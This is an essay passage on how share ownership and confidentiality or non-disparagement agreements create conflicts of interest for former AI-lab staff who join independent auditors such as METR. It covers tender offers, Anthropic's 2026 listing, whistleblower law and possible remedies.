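Financial interests are a separate problem because time alone doesn't weaken them. The SEC therefore bans auditors from holding any direct investment in a client, however long ago they acquired it. An engineer who leaves a lab with shares and waits two years will still own them unless she sells, and if they have risen in value, she will have more to lose from an unfavorable audit than on the day she left.

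## Shares and legal duties kept from the old job

If a former lab employee sells her shares, her confidentiality agreement can still bind her long afterwards. Shareholdings and confidentiality agreements are documented, unlike loyalty, so an audit organisation can find out about them before it gives her any work.

### How an audit could cost a shareholder money

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn over several years and usually keep after they leave. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A few very large holdings raise the average, but Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 2,800 employees,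 just over half, each own more than $10 million.

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic with $10 million in shares and joins an auditor. If she reports a serious flaw in Anthropic's next model, the company may have to delay the launch, and investors may value the company less. A 5% fall in the share price would cost her $500,000.

Suppose her report has a 20% chance of delaying the launch, and a delay would lower the share price by 10%. Her expected loss from reporting the flaw is then $10 million × 0.2 × 0.1 = $200,000.

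Keeping quiet could also cost her money. If the flaw has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that lowers the share price by 40%, her expected loss from silence is $10 million × 0.1 × 0.4 = $400,000. With these invented numbers, she would do better financially to report the flaw if she can't sell her shares for years, but to say nothing if she can sell them all next month, before anyone else finds it. The worst time for a shareholder to audit her old lab is therefore probably just before she can sell.

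Share prices also move a lot for reasons unrelated to audits. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An auditor with $10 million of shares at the opening price would have lost about $2.1 million in two days without any audit. Such swings make it hard for outsiders to tell how an audit affected the price, but the auditor still has a reason to avoid a further loss.

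Sending her to audit a different lab doesn't solve the problem either. If she owns Anthropic shares and audits OpenAI, she might gain from a delay at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers. She might also lose, because AI shares often fall together. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes falls at several other AI companies around the time of the listing. Her shares would give her a stake in the result, though it isn't obvious whether they would make her too harsh or too lenient.

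### Why leavers often can't sell

The simplest remedy is to sell the shares, but a private company usually restricts who can buy them and when. OpenAI's staff have mainly had to wait for tender offers, in which the company or its investors offer to buy shares at a set price. Walter (2026) lists three such offers in *OpenAI-Aktie*.

| Tender offer | Shares sold | Value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
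| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

Someone who left OpenAI in November 2025 with unsold shares would have waited about nine months for the next offer to buy them. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that outside investors bought the shares in the first two offers, but in August 2026 OpenAI itself bought them from both current and former employees. METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack that month. If METR's team had included a former OpenAI employee with shares, she might have been investigating the company while hoping to sell her shares to it.

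Beth Barnes wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares the previous year to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She said she would have sold sooner but had few chances, and that OpenAI had refused to let her donate the shares, give them to another employee or put them in a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner recommends grants). In September 2021, while still at OpenAI, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

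She wrote the comment after OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024, so she can't have sold her shares before 2023. She may well still have owned them when her team tested GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. She had done more about the shares than any rule required, and OpenAI had blocked her other attempts to get rid of them.

Anthropic's listing makes it much easier for former employees to sell their shares, though they can't sell them all immediately. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Someone with $10 million in shares who sold the maximum would still hold $5.5 million if the price didn't change. The restrictions also apply to former employees. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a schedule in the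 prospectus that releases more shares in stages during 2027.

Most employees must make later sales through a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many employees. An auditor with shares in a listed lab could commit to a similar plan before she learns what the audit has found. But she would still benefit if bad news came out after the sale date, so it would be better to finish selling before the audit starts.

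If she waits until the audit has begun, she might be unable to sell her shares. Insider trading law generally forbids selling shares on the basis of important information that the public doesn't have, and a serious unpublished flaw could easily count. The listing has therefore made it easier for her to sell before an audit but possibly harder during one.

Former OpenAI staff who still own shares depend on the company for a chance to sell them. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of that year and seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors, down from at least $1.4 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). An auditor who still owns OpenAI shares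 would have a reason to worry about any finding that might delay the listing, even if the finding had no lasting effect on the share price.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect interests, such as an index fund that owns the company's shares. Everyone else on the audit may own shares directly but must disclose them. They acknowledge that people who leave private companies can't easily sell their shares at short notice.

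Treating index funds differently makes sense. If an auditor has $500,000 in a fund and Anthropic makes up 1% of it, she indirectly owns $5,000 of Anthropic. A 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost her $500, compared with $1 million for someone who owns $10 million of shares directly.

The distinction between lead auditors and everyone else is harder to defend. A team member with $10 million of shares could choose the transcripts, run the tests and explain the results to a lead auditor who owns none. She might influence the findings more than the lead auditor does. Apollo Research's recusal rule is stricter because it applies to everyone on an evaluation, but it doesn't mention interests in a rival.

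Under a separate rule, METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, or donations that others make at their direction. This presumably includes grants from an employee's donor-advised fund. The rule keeps METR from depending on a lab's staff for its budget, but it doesn't limit which shares METR's own researchers can own.

Anthropic's matching scheme shows why such a rule might be necessary. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares (those already earned) to charity, and the company adds three times as much. If an eligible auditor accepted $1 million from such an employee, it could receive another $3 million from Anthropic. METR is giving up what could be a very large source of money.

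A pledge like Barnes's reduces a shareholder's personal interest but doesn't remove it. If a shareholder has pledged 80% of a $10 million holding, a 5% fall in the share price costs her $100,000 and her charities $400,000. If she cares a lot about those charities, she may find the second loss almost as painful as the first. Barnes's pledge was at least binding, so she couldn't quietly change her mind as the shares rose in value.

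The owner could also put her shares in a blind trust, where a trustee can sell them without telling her. This works badly for a single large holding, because she knows what she put in and has to assume that the trustee still owns it. OpenAI might also refuse to allow the transfer to the trust, as it refused Barnes's requests, and even if it agreed, the trustee would have to wait for a tender offer to sell the shares. A trustee holding Anthropic shares could sell them gradually as the restrictions end.

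| Remedy | What it leaves unsolved | Effect of the 2026 share sales and listing |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | She may have to wait, and still has her friendships and past work | Anthropic leavers can sell in stages; OpenAI leavers need another tender offer or a listing |
| Blind trust | She knows what she put in | More useful for Anthropic shares than for OpenAI shares |
| Pledge | She keeps the rest and may care about the charity | Anthropic's matching scheme may encourage more pledges |
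| Recusal | The audit loses her judgement | Still necessary for anyone with unsold shares |
| Disclosure | She has the same interest as before | Anthropic's public share price makes her stake easier to value |

An auditor can recuse herself immediately, without the lab's permission. But in an organisation as small as METR, the people who take over from her may be friends who know how much money she could lose. Disclosure is the weakest remedy on its own, for the reasons given earlier, but the audit organisation needs to know about the shares before it can apply any of the others.

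### Agreements not to criticise or reveal

When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a general release that included a promise not to disparage the company. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms and began releasing former employees from them.

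Barnes got an informal email releasing her from only two parts of the agreement. She pointed out that any change to the agreement had to be in a document signed by both sides, so the email's legal status was unclear. Lawyers had also told her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

Barnes couldn't recall the threat of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and she had assumed that the promise didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing had probably influenced her a little, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who kept agreements and could be trusted with secrets. Auditors need that reputation to get access, so even an unenforceable promise may keep them quiet. Barnes was also judging her own bias, which people tend to underestimate.

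OpenAI also said it would drop the agreement's non-solicitation clause. Such clauses often stop people from recruiting former colleagues. If a lab enforced one against the head of an audit organisation, she might be unable to recruit the people who know most about the lab.

Barnes considers confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle than promises not to disparage. Confidentiality already covers whatever someone saw inside the lab, so a promise not to disparage further restricts only criticism based on public information. When OpenAI backed away from non-disparagement promises in 2024, it therefore left the more important restriction, confidentiality, in place.

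She also thinks that labs discourage criticism informally, for example by collaborating less with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends at the lab. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni wrote after the October dismissals that his former colleagues were afraid OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account.

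### How an audit can reach the same fact

An engineer may know from her time at a lab that its monitoring system failed for two weeks in March. If she later joins a team auditing the lab's monitoring, her old confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling her teammates about the failure. Although everyone on the team has promised to keep the lab's secrets, the team's agreement with the lab doesn't automatically release her from her earlier one.

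She may not even be able to suggest that the team ask for the March records, because this would hint that something happened then. Similarly, METR warns staff in its confidentiality guidance that confirming METR doesn't have access to a model gives away information by exclusion.

METR's own duties can cause the same difficulty. It shares information about an unreleased model only with the researchers working on it, who refer to the model by a codename. Its staff also mustn't comment on labs using non-public information. A researcher who finds a problem while evaluating one model might therefore be unable to mention it to a colleague on another project.

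The team can still discover the failure for itself. It could ask for a record of when the monitoring ran over the past year and an explanation of every gap. If the two weeks in March show up as a gap, the team can investigate them without using anything the engineer knows. To show that she didn't disclose what she knew, the auditor could write its standard requests before she joins and have someone other than her decide which gaps to pursue.

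This works only if the lab hands over the record, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI refuse some requests. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR has asked for broader access, saying in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. With that access, the team could probably search the monitoring records without waiting for the lab to find them.

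Current employees might also mention the failure. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", as Boise State Public Radio reports. But if the lab chooses the interviewees, it can leave out the people who were on duty in March.

A waiver would be much simpler. The lab could agree to let former employees on the audit team discuss what they know with their colleagues, who would have to keep it as secret as everything else they see. The lab should lose little by agreeing if it wants a thorough audit. If it refused, the auditors could say so in their report.

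Without a waiver, the engineer could face a worse problem if the lab gives the team a record that shows no gap in March. If she signs the report, she endorses a statement she believes is false, but if she refuses, her colleagues will guess that something is wrong. An auditor could protect her by letting people withdraw from an audit without giving a reason, but the false record might still end up in the report.

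### What whistleblower law protects

She could take the matter to the authorities instead. American law limits a company's power to prevent this with a confidentiality agreement. An SEC rule forbids using such an agreement to stop someone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. A lab that lied to investors about its monitoring might have committed such a violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

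Under California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, developers can't use contracts to stop employees who manage serious safety risks from reporting certain catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The law is written mainly for current employees, so it may protect former employees less.

None of these laws gives her a general right to tell METR. They mostly protect reports to the government, and a lab can do many unsafe things without breaking a law. For example, a two-week monitoring failure might not be illegal. She should consult a lawyer before she talks to her team.

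Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Barnes would like labs to protect employees who report safety concerns, even when they disclose confidential information to do so. She also supports having labs mark their most important public commitments and let employees anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. If someone attached a caveat about the monitoring failure, the auditors could follow it up without the engineer having to say anything.

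### Would excluding shareholders remove the best people?

The main objection to a ban on shareholders is that it would exclude many of the people who know most about the labs. Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban only to lead auditors for this reason. Estimates suggest that about 96% of Anthropic's employees own more than $1 million of its shares, so a ban on shareholders would exclude nearly everyone who had just left the company.

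How many people an audit would lose to a ban on owning shares depends on which labs the ban covers. Suppose that, in the invented pool of 60 auditors, only the people who left a lab in the past two years still own shares in it. As with a two-year cooling-off period, each audit would then lose six people if the ban covered only the audited lab, and 30 if it covered every lab. The wider ban would deal with interests in rivals, but it would exclude five times as many people.

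The six people might still have the most useful knowledge. But Barnes wrote in an older comment that labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that this is still largely true. If so, losing a few experts would often do less damage than a lab's refusal to provide its records.

Anthropic's listing also weakens the objection, because its former employees will increasingly be able to sell their shares and join an audit. Some won't want to sell, because the shares could rise much further and a nonprofit auditor can't compensate them for the lost gain. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between the tender offers of November 2024 and August 2026. The price of each share rose by less, but anyone who sold at the first offer still missed a huge gain.

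Former OpenAI employees may have to wait until 2027 for their next chance to sell their shares. Until then, an auditor could interview them about how OpenAI's systems work, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, and leave the findings to staff who own no OpenAI shares.
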